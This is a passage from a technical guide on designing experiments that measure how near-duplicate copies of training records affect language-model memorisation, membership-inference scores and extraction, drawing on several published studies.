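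**Removal** deletes *R* tokens from the start, from the end, or at scattered positions. Cutting four words from the start of the ferry answer would give the same figures as cutting four from the end. Scattered removal gives the same Levenshtein distance but leaves far fewer long sequences intact. In tests by Shilov and colleagues, all nine shortened copies of a canary lacked the same tokens, so they were exact duplicates of one another, unlike the copies with random replacements.

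**Paraphrasing** uses a language model trained to follow instructions to reword the record. Shilov and colleagues asked Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Mistral-7B-Instruct and GPT-4o each for nine numbered rewordings of a canary that kept its meaning and its language, including any programming language. They repeated the request until they had nine different rewordings. They sampled from GPT-4o at temperature 1, and from the other two at temperature 0.6, using only the most probable tokens that together made up 90% of the probability.

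Another edit changes the tokens without changing the words. Liu and colleagues flipped each letter between upper and lower case with a set probability, so that "The green ferry" might become "tHE GrEen fERry". A person can still read this easily, but the copy may share hardly any tokens with the original because the tokeniser splits it differently. Flipping half the letters gives the greatest variety. Liu and colleagues also combined this edit with replacement, flipping letters only in the tokens they had not replaced.

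### Where to put the edits

Two copies with the same number of replaced tokens can differ greatly in how much unbroken text they keep. A researcher can spread the replacements evenly by cutting the record into *R* segments of equal length and replacing one random token in each. Choosing all *R* positions at random from the whole record instead leaves some long stretches untouched.

In 2024, Shilov and colleagues measured the longest run of tokens shared by any two copies of the same canary. With four replacements per copy, the run averaged 61 tokens when the positions were random and 41 when they were evenly spaced. With eight, the averages were 42 and 22. These lengths matter if the test is meant to include deduplication, because a common method removes repeated runs of 50 tokens or more. On average, four evenly spaced replacements were enough to get below that limit, compared with eight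 at random positions. The AUC of the membership test was almost the same for both placements.

Liu and colleagues wanted training texts that shared no n-gram of a given length with the original, so they replaced tokens at a fixed interval. Replacing every fourth token, for example, leaves no run of four original tokens in place. Their looser version, which gave every token the same chance of replacement, can leave such runs intact.

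The researcher must also decide whether to edit the same positions in every copy. Suppose nine copies of a 100-token record each have ten tokens replaced. If the positions differ from copy to copy, each original token remains in 8.1 of the nine copies on average. If the positions are the same, 90 tokens remain in all nine copies and the other ten in none, so the model can learn those ten only from the intact original. Shilov and colleagues tried three arrangements: evenly spaced positions that were the same in every copy, random positions that were the same in every copy, and random positions that differed between copies. The choice made little difference to memorisation in their tests. They made the third their default because they considered it the most realistic.

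Replacing the same ten tokens in every copy matters much more when the original is absent from training, because those tokens then appear in none of the copies. The substitutes should also differ between copies, so that the model doesn't learn a shared error in place of the original.

### Checking the distance

Levenshtein distance is usually the best single measure, because it also works for edits that change the length. Shilov and colleagues compared six measures by how closely they tracked the effect of edited copies on memorisation. Levenshtein distance and two close relatives did well for replacement, insertion and shuffling. Measures that count shared tokens regardless of order gave every shuffled copy a distance of zero. Jaccard distance, the share of sequences that two texts do not have in common, was close to the maximum for most edited copies when applied to sequences of 13 tokens.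 In the ferry answer, for example, the two replacements break all eight sequences of 13 words.

Dividing each distance by the length of the longer text makes distances comparable when copies vary in length. Liu and colleagues define similarity as one minus this normalised distance, which gives 0.90 for the replacement examples and 0.05 for the paraphrase.

N-gram overlap is a useful second figure, though it can mislead by itself: the insertion and shuffling examples keep the same number of sequences but have Levenshtein distances of 3 and 10. For random replacement, overlap also provides a test of the code that makes the copies. An n-gram survives in place only if all *R* replacements miss it, so a record of *L* tokens should on average keep

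$$(L-n+1)\,\binom{L-n}{R}\Big/\binom{L}{R}$$

of its n-grams. For ten replacements in 100 tokens, this predicts 63 of the 97 four-token sequences. Shilov and colleagues measured 65 for random substitutes. Repeated phrases may explain the small excess, since they counted a sequence wherever it occurred in the copy. A much higher figure would suggest that some replacements changed nothing, and a much lower one that they changed more tokens than intended.

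### Common faults

One replacement can become several tokens if the masked model and the model under test split text differently. Shilov and colleagues had to turn each RoBERTa substitute back into text and split it again with the tokeniser of the model under test, which made some copies slightly longer than 100 tokens. If "velvet" replaces a single token and the model under test splits it into "vel" and "vet", the Levenshtein distance is 2 instead of 1, and every later token moves along by one. The researcher can find such copies by counting their tokens with that model's tokeniser, then either discard those of the wrong length, though this favours common words as substitutes, or keep them and report the measured distance instead of *R*. Drawing substitutes from the vocabulary of the model under test, as Meeus and colleagues did, largely avoids the mismatch.

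A substitute can also be the original token. This hardly ever happens with random draws from 50,265 tokens, but a good masked model will often rank the original among its top ten. If it always did, and the code didn't exclude it, one in ten replacements would have no effect at *k* = 10. Removing the original from the list before drawing prevents this, and the fix can be tested by checking that the Hamming distance equals *R* wherever the length has not changed. Some substitutes are different tokens but the same word, such as "Harbour" for "harbour", so comparing the copies in lower case also helps.

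Short records can also produce identical copies by chance. If one token is replaced in a 20-token answer and each position has nine possible substitutes, only 180 different copies are possible. The chance that at least two of nine copies are identical is about 18%. Comparing the copies directly will find any repeats.

In question-and-answer records, an edit may change the fact under test. The key word in the ferry answer is "seven". With two random replacements among 20 words, each copy has a 10% chance of losing it, and the chance that at least one of nine copies does so is 61%. Plausible substitutes make this harder to notice, because a masked model is likely to replace "seven" with another hour, leaving a normal sentence with the wrong time. A researcher can search the copies for the key word or protect its position from edits. With protection, the fact appears correctly in every copy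 while the rest of the answer varies, so the model gets more practice at that word than at the others. Protection makes sense when the test measures whether the model gives the right time. When the test measures verbatim recall of the whole answer, it is better to allow edits at every position and record which copies lost the fact.

Paraphrases often change too little of the wording. Of the 97 four-token sequences in a 100-token canary, Llama-3's paraphrases kept about 8 on average, Mistral's 16 and GPT-4o's 29. GPT-4o's average is not far below the 33 that remained when Shilov and colleagues replaced 25 tokens at random. Its overlap also varied widely between canaries, with a standard deviation of about 22, so some of its paraphrases must have been close to copies. Any memorisation they cause could come from the shared wording rather than the shared meaning. To separate the two, a researcher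 can set a maximum four-token overlap and regenerate any paraphrase that exceeds it. Someone should also read a sample, because a paraphrase can pass that check and still leave out a fact from the original.

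## How to add the copies to training and what to compare them with

After training on near-duplicates of a record, a model may predict the record well because it learned from them, because the record is easy to predict, or because it learned mostly from a single intact copy. To tell these cases apart, a researcher compares several versions of the experiment, or arms, which differ only in the copies that go into training. The researcher chooses at random which records the model trains on at all.

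### Choosing the records by chance

Shilov and colleagues tossed a coin for each of their 200 canaries to decide whether to train on it, along with all its copies, and ended up with 100 included and 100 excluded. Two hundred fair coin tosses split exactly evenly only about 6% of the time, so a researcher who wants equal groups can instead shuffle the list and include the first half, which is just as fair.

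Any systematic difference between the groups can look like memorisation. *Hubble* (Wei, Godbole and colleagues) gives the example of WikiMIA, a benchmark for membership tests that compares Wikipedia articles from before a model's training data ended with later articles the model has not seen. Other researchers found that dates and similar clues distinguished the later articles from the earlier ones, so a test could score well without detecting any memorisation. The Hubble models, an open family built for memorisation research, avoid this problem because each inserted text was randomly assigned to appear 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times in the training data.

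Some researchers instead compare the groups afterwards. Noor, Lyu and Jiang (2026), in *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models*, took email addresses and phone numbers from separate records of one dataset, using some for training and holding back others. They found no significant difference between the two groups in length or in the mix of emails and phone numbers. Such checks are useful but cover only the properties that researchers measure, while random assignment also balances unmeasured properties on average.

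It also takes almost no work to run the membership test on the model before the extra training. The AUC should be close to 0.5 at that point. With 100 records on each side, chance typically moves it by about 0.04, so a starting value of 0.65 would suggest a fault in the groups or the code.

Each record should keep the same assignment in every arm. Shilov and colleagues reused their canaries and coin tosses when they trained on exact copies, which made their comparison much more precise. Across five sets of canaries, the AUC for copies with ten replaced tokens had a standard deviation of 0.016, roughly as much as one more exact copy changes the AUC at that level. When they compared each set with its own exact-copy runs, the result varied by only about a fifth of a copy.

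### The arms

The table lists the arms of a full experiment. Shilov and colleagues measured the scores on GPT-Neo 1.3B with the membership test that divides the model's loss by a second model's loss.

| Arm | What the model trains on | Wrong conclusion it rules out | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unseen records | Neither the record nor any copy | The model memorised text that it could have predicted anyway | 0.5 by definition |
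| One copy | The original, once | The near-duplicates caused memorisation that the original would have caused alone | 0.61 |
| Rising number of exact copies | The original, two to ten times | Editing a text makes a model memorise it more than plain repetition does | 0.96 with ten copies |
| Near-duplicates with the original | The original and nine edited copies | Only exact copies add to memorisation | 0.92 with ten tokens replaced |
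| Near-duplicates without the original | Edited copies only | Deleting the intact record is enough to protect it | Not tested |

Comparing the near-duplicate arm only with unseen records cannot show how much of the regurgitation the edited copies cause. Suppose the original and nine edited copies together give a score of 0.92, against 0.5 for unseen records. The original alone gives 0.61, and the original with nine exact copies gives 0.96. The copies therefore add a great deal, but the edits slightly reduce what they add. The intermediate exact-copy runs show how many exact copies would have the same effect as the nine edited ones.

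In the arm without the original, a tenth near-duplicate should take its place, so that both near-duplicate arms contain the same amount of text. The researcher still scores the model on the original and compares the result with the score for unseen records. Only this arm shows what happens when a developer deletes the intact record but misses the variants.

The unseen records must come from the same generator or source as the others, because a model can complete some texts without having trained on them. The Stanford AI Lab describes a case in which Pythia 6.9B, prompted with a list of liver enzyme abbreviations, reproduced a continuation that occurred only once in its training data. An earlier version of the model, saved before it had trained on that text, produced the same continuation, so the output did not show that the model had memorised the text from a single copy.

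The model can also be compared with a second model trained without the new sequences. In *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, Huang, Yang and Potts (2024) started two models from the same saved version of Pythia and continued training both on the same data, except that new sequences replaced some of the text for one of them. The other model, the control, shows how well the first would have predicted those sequences without training on them. The control correctly predicted about a quarter of the tokens in the sequences that the first model had memorised.

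Comparing the trained-on records with unseen ones needs no extra training run, but the two sets contain different texts. A control model allows a comparison on exactly the same text. A researcher can make both comparisons by training a second model with the coin tosses reversed, so that each record is in the training data of only one model.

The optimiser, the procedure that turns each batch of text into a change in the weights, relies on running averages from earlier batches. If these start empty, the first few batches have too much influence. For their main tests, Huang and colleagues rebuilt the averages by first training on a million ordinary examples. Finished models usually can be downloaded only without these averages, so someone who uses one should at least keep the inserted copies out of the first batches.

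### What the experiment costs

In Shilov and colleagues' setup, one run is a single pass through 100 books, 8.8 million tokens in all, with the copies inserted. It takes about two hours on one A100, a data-centre processor made by Nvidia. They trained with ten numbers of exact copies and eight levels of token replacement, and did everything five times with new canaries. These figures imply a total of 90 runs:

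$$(10 + 8) \times 5 \times 2\ \text{hours} = 180\ \text{GPU-hours}$$

This estimate covers one model and one type of edit. It already includes the one-copy arm, which is the lowest of the ten exact-copy levels, and the unseen records add nothing to it. The arm without the original would add 40 runs and 80 GPU-hours if it covered all eight levels of replacement, or 15 runs and 30 GPU-hours if it covered three.

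Larger models take more compute to train. Huang and colleagues needed about 16 hours on one A100 to train a model with 2.8 billion weights on a million examples of 256 tokens each, compared with three hours for a model with 160 million weights. Training the Hubble models, which have up to 8 billion weights, from scratch took 200,000 GPU-hours, more than a thousand times the estimate above. Training from scratch lets researchers measure memorisation in pretraining itself, whereas continuing to pretrain a finished model only imitates that process.

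One way to save money is to give different records different numbers of copies within a single run, as Noor and colleagues and the Hubble developers did. That run shows how memorisation changes with the number of copies, but it has fewer records at each number. If Shilov and colleagues had divided their 100 trained-on canaries evenly among ten different numbers of copies, each group would have had only ten canaries. By a standard approximation, the uncertainty of an AUC near 0.75 would then have grown from about 0.03 to 0.09.

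The levels would also have contained different texts, and some texts are easier to memorise than others. Noor and colleagues tested for this by training Gemma 2 2B on the same 50 emails and phone numbers at five frequencies. The share the model reproduced rose from 0% with one copy to 36% with five, 90% with ten and 98% with 50. This confirmed that repetition, rather than the choice of texts, caused the rise in their main results.

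### Where to put the copies

Shilov and colleagues inserted all ten copies of a canary at random positions in one book. The model reads at most 2,048 tokens at a time. If the training program cuts each book into consecutive windows of that length, an average book of about 88,000 tokens fills about 43 windows. The chance that at least two of the ten copies fall in the same window is then about 68%. On average, roughly one copy in ten has an earlier copy in its window.

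When two copies are in the same context window, the model can use attention to take the right tokens from the earlier copy instead of predicting them from its weights. This lowers the loss on the later copy, so training on it changes the weights less and probably adds less to memorisation.

In the exact-copy runs, some copies also follow another in the same window, so most of the effect cancels out. The match is imperfect because a near-duplicate run always has ten texts in the book, whereas the exact-copy run with the same score has fewer. With seven exact copies, only about one in fifteen follows another in its window. However, a model can copy less reliably from an edited copy than from an exact one. These two differences have opposite effects, and both are probably small.

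Allowing only one copy per window avoids the problem, and this is easy to do because ten copies need only ten of the 43 windows. Hubble follows this rule. It places each inserted text between two existing documents, with a separating marker on either side, and never lets the text run past the end of a window. With random placement, a 100-token copy has about a 5% chance of being split between two windows, which leaves the second part without the first part as context.

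It also matters when the copies appear in training. Wei and colleagues trained six models with one billion weights each and inserted the texts only during certain stages. When all the copies appeared in the first quarter of training, the finished model had not memorised them. When they all appeared in the last quarter, it memorised more than a model that had received them throughout. Much of the memorisation that Eichin and colleagues observed in Pythia happened early in training, but unlike inserted text, text that is common in a corpus keeps appearing without the researcher having to arrange it.

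If the exact copies happened to come later in training than the edited ones, the experiment would exaggerate how much editing reduces memorisation. The simplest safeguard is to draw one list of positions for each record and use it in every arm, so that the third edited copy goes where the third exact copy went.

### How many copies to use

The experiment needs enough copies for the model to show some memorisation, but not so many that every arm gets a perfect score. The right number depends on the measure, the corpus size, the model and the training settings.

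In 2024, Huang and colleagues asked whether a single copy could ever be enough for verbatim memorisation in pretraining. Of the sequences that Pythia 6.9B had memorised, 94% occurred at least once in every five million training examples, or roughly 20 times in the whole corpus. They examined the remaining 6% by hand and found that none was a convincing case of learning from one copy:

- 54% were templates whose variable parts mostly appeared in the prompt.
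- 21% were variants of other texts in the corpus, with different spacing, punctuation or wording.
- 17% followed a pattern, such as a numbered series, that the model could simply continue.
- 8% combined common phrases in a way that the prompt made clear.

The variants matter most for research on near-duplicates. One was a passage from the Psalms with verse numbers in the text. An exact search found it only once or twice, but the corpus presumably contained the same verses in many other formats. Variants already in the training data can also spoil a controlled experiment, because the "zero copies" arm then includes near-duplicates of the record being tested.

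To guard against this, Huang and colleagues took their sequences from sources published after Pythia's training data ended, and checked that none shared more than 50 characters with that data. The Hubble team searched their corpus for the texts they planned to insert and removed 7,540 matching documents, less than 0.002% of the corpus. A study of near-duplicates should also search for close variants.

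Huang and colleagues then tested single copies. They inserted a new sequence into one batch, trained for 200 more steps, and measured the longest stretch the model could reproduce. With 128 examples per batch, the 6.9-billion-weight model reproduced about 12 tokens at best, and about 5 when the sequence's tokens were in random order. Larger batches gave shorter stretches, because each sequence contributes less to the change in the weights. Pythia's original training used batches of 1,024, so a single copy would have had even less effect. Shilov and colleagues used batches of two, which is one reason ten copies left such a clear trace in their models.

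Extracting canaries takes more repetition than reaching a high AUC. With ten exact copies, the AUC was 0.96, but the model exactly reproduced only 4 of the 100 canaries from a 50-token prompt. A researcher who wants to measure extraction needs more copies or a larger model.

#### Corpus size

Adding copies of a text increases memorisation less in a larger corpus. Wei and colleagues found this on nearly every measure when they inserted the same texts, the same number of times, into corpora of 100 billion and 500 billion tokens. In the 8-billion-parameter model trained on 500 billion tokens, a loss-based membership test on passages from little-read books gave an AUC of 0.54 for one copy, 0.56 for four, 0.73 for 16 and almost 1 for 64.

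The number of copies per million tokens is worth reporting, but it does not make separate experiments comparable. Ten copies in 8.8 million tokens is about 35,000 times the frequency of 16 copies in Hubble's 500 billion. The Hubble model still showed traces of a text with 16 copies, so frequency is not all that matters. The two experiments also differ in model size, text length, batch size and learning rate.

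The inserted text should make up only a small share of the corpus, because heavy repetition can damage the model as a whole. Wei and colleagues cite earlier research that found serious damage when repeated text exceeded 3% of the training data. Their insertions made up 0.08% of the smaller corpus, and Shilov and colleagues' insertions made up about 1.1% of theirs. In Noor and colleagues' study, about 10% of the fine-tuning examples were inserted copies.

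When a training run includes many different inserted texts, training on one might affect the memorisation of another. To check, Wei and colleagues trained three extra models, each with only one category of inserted text (copyright, privacy or test questions). Each model's results on its own category were similar to those of the model trained on all three.

#### Differences between models

Noor and colleagues' audit (November 2026) shows how much the number of copies needed varies between models. They fine-tuned four small models on 75,000 ordinary examples and 800 email addresses and phone numbers, each appearing 1 to 50 times. They then gave each model the text before each address or number and checked whether the output contained it.

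| Copies in the data | Llama 3.2 1B | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 3 1B | VaultGemma 1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0.8% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 0.2% | 9.1% | 0% | 0% |
| 5 | 16.4% | 46.9% | 0% | 0% |
| 10 | 64.4% | 88.1% | 1.1% | 0% |
| 20 | 94.7% | 94.0% | 7.7% | 6.3% |
| 50 | 100% | 100% | 61.7% | 45.8% |

A test with ten copies would have found severe leakage in Gemma 2 and none in VaultGemma, which Google pretrained with a method that limits the influence of any single sequence. When the right range is unknown, testing widely spaced numbers of copies is a better start than testing every number from one to ten.

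The number of times a model trains on a text is the number of copies in the data multiplied by the number of passes through the data. Noor and colleagues made three passes, so a text with ten copies came up 30 times. Shilov and colleagues made one pass, so each copy came up once.

Huang and colleagues' doubts about single copies concerned long sequences in pretraining and do not apply to short values in fine-tuning. In another part of the audit, with training settings chosen separately for each model, Gemma 3 reproduced about 30% of the values that had only one copy, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points between runs.

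#### Training settings

The same copies can also have very different effects in the same model. When Noor and colleagues capped the adjustment that any one example could cause, extraction from Llama 3.2 with ten copies fell from 64% to 2%.

Zhang and Emami (2026), in *Memory Dial*, studied this kind of effect by keeping exposure constant and changing the loss. They inserted the same 50 questions and answers from each of five benchmarks into the training data of six models and held back another 950 per benchmark. Their loss is a mixture:

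$$\text{loss} = (1-\alpha)\,\text{loss}_{\text{ordinary}} + \alpha\,\text{loss}_{\text{sharpened}}$$

The sharpened part uses the model's probabilities at a temperature of 0.1, which exaggerates the differences between them. If the model gives a wrong token a probability of 0.6 and the right one 0.4, sharpening changes these to about 0.98 and 0.02, and the loss on the right token rises from 0.9 to 4.1. Training then pushes much harder to make the right token the most probable one, which it must be for greedy decoding to output it.

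Zhang and Emami trained each model with six values of α, from 0 to 1, and three random seeds. Accuracy on the inserted questions increased with α in all 30 combinations of model and benchmark, at rates equivalent to 3 to 38 percentage points over the full range of α. Accuracy on the unseen questions hardly changed. Each benchmark had only 50 inserted questions, so the smallest increases amount to one or two questions.

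One of their supporting measurements is hard to interpret. The gap in perplexity between unseen and inserted text shrank as α rose, which they take as a sign of stronger memorisation, but memorising the inserted text would normally widen the gap. The accuracy results are still good evidence that the number of exposures alone does not determine memorisation. An experiment on near-duplicates needs to do the reverse and change only the copies, keeping the loss, learning rate, batch size and number of passes the same in every arm.

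A short pilot can show whether the settings are suitable. It involves training once with one copy and once with ten, which takes about four GPU-hours in Shilov and colleagues' setup. If the two AUCs are far apart and the higher one is still below 1, the full experiment can go ahead. In their tests, the smallest GPT-Neo model reached an AUC of only 0.61 with ten exact copies, which leaves almost no room to distinguish one kind of edit from another. With GPT-Neo 1.3B and 1.5 times their usual learning rate, the AUC was already close to 1 with more than six copies, so further copies could hardly raise it.

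## How much a token-edited copy counts compared with an exact copy

In GPT-Neo 1.3B, a copy with one token in ten replaced adds about two-thirds as much to memorisation of the original as an exact copy does. A copy with half its tokens replaced adds about a fifth as much. These figures come from a 2026 study by Shilov and colleagues, which introduced the exact duplicate equivalent (ρ) for such comparisons, where 1 means the same effect as an exact copy and 0 means no effect.

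### Calculating the exact duplicate equivalent

1. Train a model on the original and its near-duplicates, *n* texts in all, and measure the AUC of a membership test on the original.
2. Train the same starting model on one exact copy, then on two, and so on, to get a curve of AUC against the number of exact copies.
3. Find the number of exact copies, ν (nu), at which the curve reaches the AUC from step 1.
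4. Subtract the original from both counts and divide:

$$\rho = \frac{\nu - 1}{n - 1}$$

The AUC from step 1 usually falls between two points on the curve, so ν has to be interpolated. If six exact copies give an AUC of 0.910 and seven give 0.930, an AUC of 0.917 lies 35% of the way between them, and ν is 6.35. Shilov and colleagues first smooth the curve by averaging each point with its neighbours, so that noise in a single training run doesn't distort the result.

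In the run they use as an illustration, the model trained on ten texts: the original and nine copies with ten tokens replaced in each. The AUC matched that of 6.36 exact copies, so

$$\rho = \frac{6.36 - 1}{10 - 1} \approx 0.60$$

The nine edited copies had the same effect as 5.36 exact copies. Without the subtraction, ρ would include the original's effect, and even nine copies with no effect would give a ρ of 0.1. ρ averaged 0.65 over five runs, with a standard deviation of 0.02. That spread is too small for the illustrated run to be one of the five, so it was probably a separate run.

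Comparing AUCs directly would overstate the effect of edited copies, because the AUC cannot exceed 1 and each further copy raises it by less. The average AUCs given earlier were 0.61 for one exact copy, 0.96 for ten exact copies and 0.92 with ten tokens replaced. The edited copies therefore produced 88% of the gain from one exact copy to ten, but had the same effect as only 65% as many exact copies.

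This affects how to read the results that Shilov and colleagues published in 2024, before they introduced ρ. They used CroissantLLM, a French and English model with 1.3 billion weights. The AUC was 0.90 with ten exact copies, 0.87 when each near-duplicate had four tokens replaced, 0.68 with 32 replaced, and 0.59 with a single copy. They concluded that the model memorised lightly edited copies almost as well as exact ones. But the drop of 0.03 with four tokens replaced may not be negligible, because in the 2026 tests a smaller drop, from 0.964 to 0.943, was equivalent to losing two of the nine added copies.

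### Replaced tokens

The table gives averages for GPT-Neo 1.3B from the membership test that divides the model's loss by a second model's loss. Each record has 100 tokens, and the substitutes are words that fit the context. The last column gives the expected share of the original's four-token sequences that remain unchanged in their original positions.

| Tokens replaced | AUC | ρ | Exact copies equivalent to nine edited ones | Four-token sequences intact |
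|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.96 | 0.90 | 8.1 | 0.96 |
| 5 | 0.94 | 0.78 | 7.0 | 0.81 |
| 10 | 0.92 | 0.65 | 5.8 | 0.65 |
| 15 | 0.90 | 0.52 | 4.7 | 0.52 |
| 20 | 0.88 | 0.45 | 4.1 | 0.40 |
| 25 | 0.86 | 0.40 | 3.6 | 0.31 |
| 50 | 0.75 | 0.19 | 1.7 | 0.06 |
| 75 | 0.68 | 0.08 | 0.7 | 0.003 |

At every level of editing, the model memorised the original less well from edited copies than from the same number of exact copies. Edited copies still have a substantial effect, and two copies with ten tokens replaced count for more than a single exact copy.

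The results fall between the predictions of the two imaginary models described earlier. With ten random replacements, the exact-match model would learn the original token at about 8% of the positions in a copy, and the tolerant model at 90%. The measured ρ of 0.65 is closer to the tolerant model's figure. With 50 replacements, the measured ρ of 0.19 lies between the two models' figures of 1% and 50%.

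At 5, 10 and 15 replacements, ρ is nearly equal to the share of four-token sequences that remain intact, as would happen if a copy helped the model predict a token only when that token and the three before it were original. This pattern was noticed after the fact and has not been tested as a prediction. It fails at 50 replacements, where only 6% of the sequences remain intact but ρ is 0.19. It also fails for random substitutes, which leave the same share of sequences intact but have a lower ρ (0.54 at ten replacements).

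### Inserted, reordered and missing tokens

Shilov and colleagues also measured ρ for copies that they altered in other ways, again using GPT-Neo 1.3B.

| Change to the 100-token record | ρ |
|---|---|
| One random token between 20-token pieces | 0.83 |
| Ten random tokens between 20-token pieces | 0.70 |
| 20-token pieces scattered through the training data | 0.48 |
| Ten-token pieces scattered through the training data | 0.31 |
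| One random token between every two original tokens | 0.21 |
| Pieces shuffled, with 10% of token pairs reversed | about 0.53 |
| Ten-token pieces shuffled, with 50% of token pairs reversed | 0.44 |
| 20 evenly spaced tokens removed | 0.38 |

Inserting tokens into a copy reduces its contribution to memorisation less than replacing tokens does. Putting ten random tokens into each of the four gaps between 20-token pieces adds 40 tokens, yet ρ is 0.70, slightly higher than when only ten tokens are replaced. An insertion keeps all the original tokens in order, whereas a replacement removes one. Levenshtein distance counts both as one edit, so two copies at the same distance can differ in how much they add to memorisation.

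The 20-token pieces also show that short sequences alone do not explain ρ. Cutting a record into these pieces preserves 85 of its 97 four-token sequences regardless of how far apart the pieces are placed, but ρ falls as the distance between them grows.

Shuffling appears to be more harmful. When 10% of token pairs are in the wrong order, ρ falls to about 0.53, which Shilov and colleagues take as evidence that memorisation is highly sensitive to order. But 10% is a bigger change than it sounds. Suppose a record consists of ten pieces of ten tokens, and each odd-numbered piece swaps places with the next one. This reverses only about 10% of the token pairs (500 of 4,950), yet no piece still follows the one that originally came before it.

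Heavier shuffling causes a surprisingly small further drop in ρ. With half the token pairs reversed, ten-token pieces still have a ρ of 0.44, compared with 0.31 when the same pieces are scattered through the training data. Having the rest of the record nearby therefore helps the model memorise, even when it is in the wrong order.

When tokens are removed from a copy, their position matters most. A copy that loses a block from its start or end keeps more of its effect than one that loses the same number of scattered tokens. Removing the end reduces the effect slightly less than removing the start, probably because the remaining tokens keep their original context. Removing 20 evenly spaced tokens leaves no intact run longer than four tokens, but ρ is still 0.38. Replacing those 20 tokens with plausible substitutes reduces the effect slightly less than removing them.

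### Other models and settings

Shilov and colleagues repeated the replacement tests on three other models: Google's Gemma-2B, Microsoft's Phi-2 and Meta's Llama-3.2-1B. With ten tokens replaced, ρ ranged from 0.60 for Gemma-2B to 0.65 for GPT-Neo. With 50 replaced, it ranged from 0.13 to 0.19. The models have different developers and training data, so their similar results are good evidence that the effect is not peculiar to GPT-Neo.

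The learning rate, which controls how much each batch changes the weights, had a large effect on the AUC but little on ρ. A higher learning rate strengthens memorisation of exact and edited copies alike. Because ρ measures edited copies relative to exact ones, most of this effect cancels out, as intended.

The effect of model size was less clear. GPT-Neo models with 1.3 and 2.7 billion weights had similar values of ρ, while the version with 125 million weights had slightly higher ones. Shilov and colleagues suggest that small models may rely more on surface patterns. However, the smallest model memorised so little that a small error in its AUC would change ρ considerably.

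The choice of membership test barely changed ρ. With 20 tokens replaced, ρ was 0.455 when the test used the model's loss alone, 0.452 when it divided that loss by a second model's loss, and 0.455 for Min-K% Prob, which uses only the 20% of tokens to which the model assigned the lowest probabilities. This agreement shows that ρ is not an artefact of one scoring formula, but the tests are not independent replications because they all scored the same trained models.

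Near-duplicates from a real corpus gave similar or higher values than copies made by replacing tokens. Using sequences from SlimPajama, Shilov and colleagues measured a ρ of 0.71 for near-duplicates at a Levenshtein distance of 1 to 10, 0.67 at 21 to 30, and 0.32 at 41 to 50. The value at 21 to 30 is well above the 0.40 they found for 25 replaced tokens. This may be because natural edits often fall close together, as when only the name and population change in a template, which leaves longer stretches intact. The test was small, however. It used 50 sequences, and the model trained on half of them.

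All the tests used continued pretraining on models with fewer than 3 billion weights, and every test used nine near-duplicates. Nobody has measured ρ in a model trained from scratch on a large corpus, where copies of a text may be billions of tokens apart. Because ρ is divided by the number of copies, applying it to a different number assumes that each additional copy has the same relative effect. On that assumption, 20 copies with five replaced tokens each would count as about 16 exact ones. The real figure could be higher, because random errors in different copies cancel out better as the number of copies grows.

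### Near-duplicates without the original

Shilov and colleagues always included the original among the training texts. In *Near-Duplicate Families Break Exact-Record Membership Inference*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026; not the group that studied reconstruction) tested what happens when it is left out. They collected news passages that had near-duplicates in CC-News, a public archive of news articles. They fine-tuned many copies of Pythia 2.8B, varying whether the training data contained a passage, its near-duplicates, both or neither. A passage had up to eight near-duplicates, and the researchers removed identical copies.

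| Versions of the training data compared | AUC |
|---|---|
| The passage alone, against neither | 0.87 |
| Near-duplicates alone, against neither | 0.98 |
| Passage and near-duplicates, against near-duplicates alone | 0.75 |

Fine-tuning on near-duplicates alone changed the model's score on the passage more than fine-tuning on the passage itself did, presumably because there were more near-duplicates. The model's loss made it look as though it had seen the passage during fine-tuning, when it had not. The researchers set a membership test to wrongly flag 1% of unseen passages that had no near-duplicates in the data. When the data did contain near-duplicates, the same test wrongly flagged 99.7% of unseen passages.

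These results strengthen the case that near-duplicates have an effect even without an exact copy in the training data. When the training data is unknown, a high AUC could therefore result from training on the text itself or on its variants.

The last row of the table shows that an exact copy still has a detectable effect of its own. In a further test on GPT-2, the group kept eight exact copies of a Wikipedia passage in the training data and could detect whether a ninth had been added, with an AUC of about 0.87. Memorisation had therefore not levelled off after eight copies, at least in that setting.

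They also varied how closely the near-duplicates resembled the passage and how often the near-duplicates appeared, then tried to detect the exact passage among them. They measured how many times more likely the test was to flag a passage that was in the training data than one that was not. Without near-duplicates, this ratio was 66. With two near-duplicate exposures, it stayed between 56 and 65, even when the copies were almost identical to the original. With 16 exposures, it fell to 10 for moderately close copies and 7 for the closest. The number of copies therefore did more to mask the original than their exact similarity did, although even 16 very close copies did not hide it completely.

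### From membership tests to extraction

Shilov and colleagues also tried to extract the canaries. They gave each model the first 50 or 75 tokens of a canary, generated the rest by greedy decoding, and compared the output with the original using BLEU. The table gives average scores over 100 canaries.

| Copies in training | GPT-Neo 1.3B, 50-token prompt | GPT-Neo 2.7B, 50-token prompt | GPT-Neo 2.7B, 75-token prompt |
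|---|---|---|---|
| Ten exact copies | 0.175 | 0.308 | 0.405 |
| Original and nine copies, 1 token replaced | 0.149 | 0.276 | 0.337 |
| Original and nine copies, 5 replaced | 0.134 | 0.237 | 0.252 |
| Original and nine copies, 10 replaced | 0.108 | 0.170 | 0.203 |
| Original and nine copies, 25 replaced | 0.080 | 0.106 | 0.153 |
| Original and nine copies, 50 replaced | 0.062 | 0.073 | 0.111 |
| One copy | 0.062 | 0.059 | 0.095 |

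Edited copies made the canaries easier to extract, but exact copies had a larger effect. Replacing even one token per near-duplicate lowered the average extraction score for both models and both prompt lengths. No single drop is convincing on its own, because scores varied greatly between canaries, but the steady decline as edits increased is more persuasive. In the larger model with ten exact copies and a 50-token prompt, the mean score was 0.308 and the standard deviation was 0.282. Only five of the 100 canaries came out word for word, so the average mostly reflects partial matches.

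Extraction, measured by BLEU, also fell faster than the AUC of the membership test as more tokens were replaced. In GPT-Neo 1.3B, nine additional copies with ten tokens replaced in each produced 88% of the AUC gain from nine additional exact copies, but only 41% of the BLEU gain. With 50 tokens replaced, the membership test still detected an effect, but the BLEU score was no better than for a single copy.

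Shilov and colleagues conclude that near-duplicates contribute to extraction much as they do to membership tests. Near-duplicates increase both measures, but the figures don't show that ρ is the same for both. The AUC levels off as copies accumulate, while extraction may rise faster with each copy, because a long continuation needs nearly every token to be right. The two percentages could therefore reflect the same ρ. Testing this would require BLEU scores for two to nine exact copies, which the study does not report. Without those scores, a ρ of 0.65 describes how detectable a text becomes and is only a rough guide to how often a model will reproduce it.

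### Separating memorised text from common text

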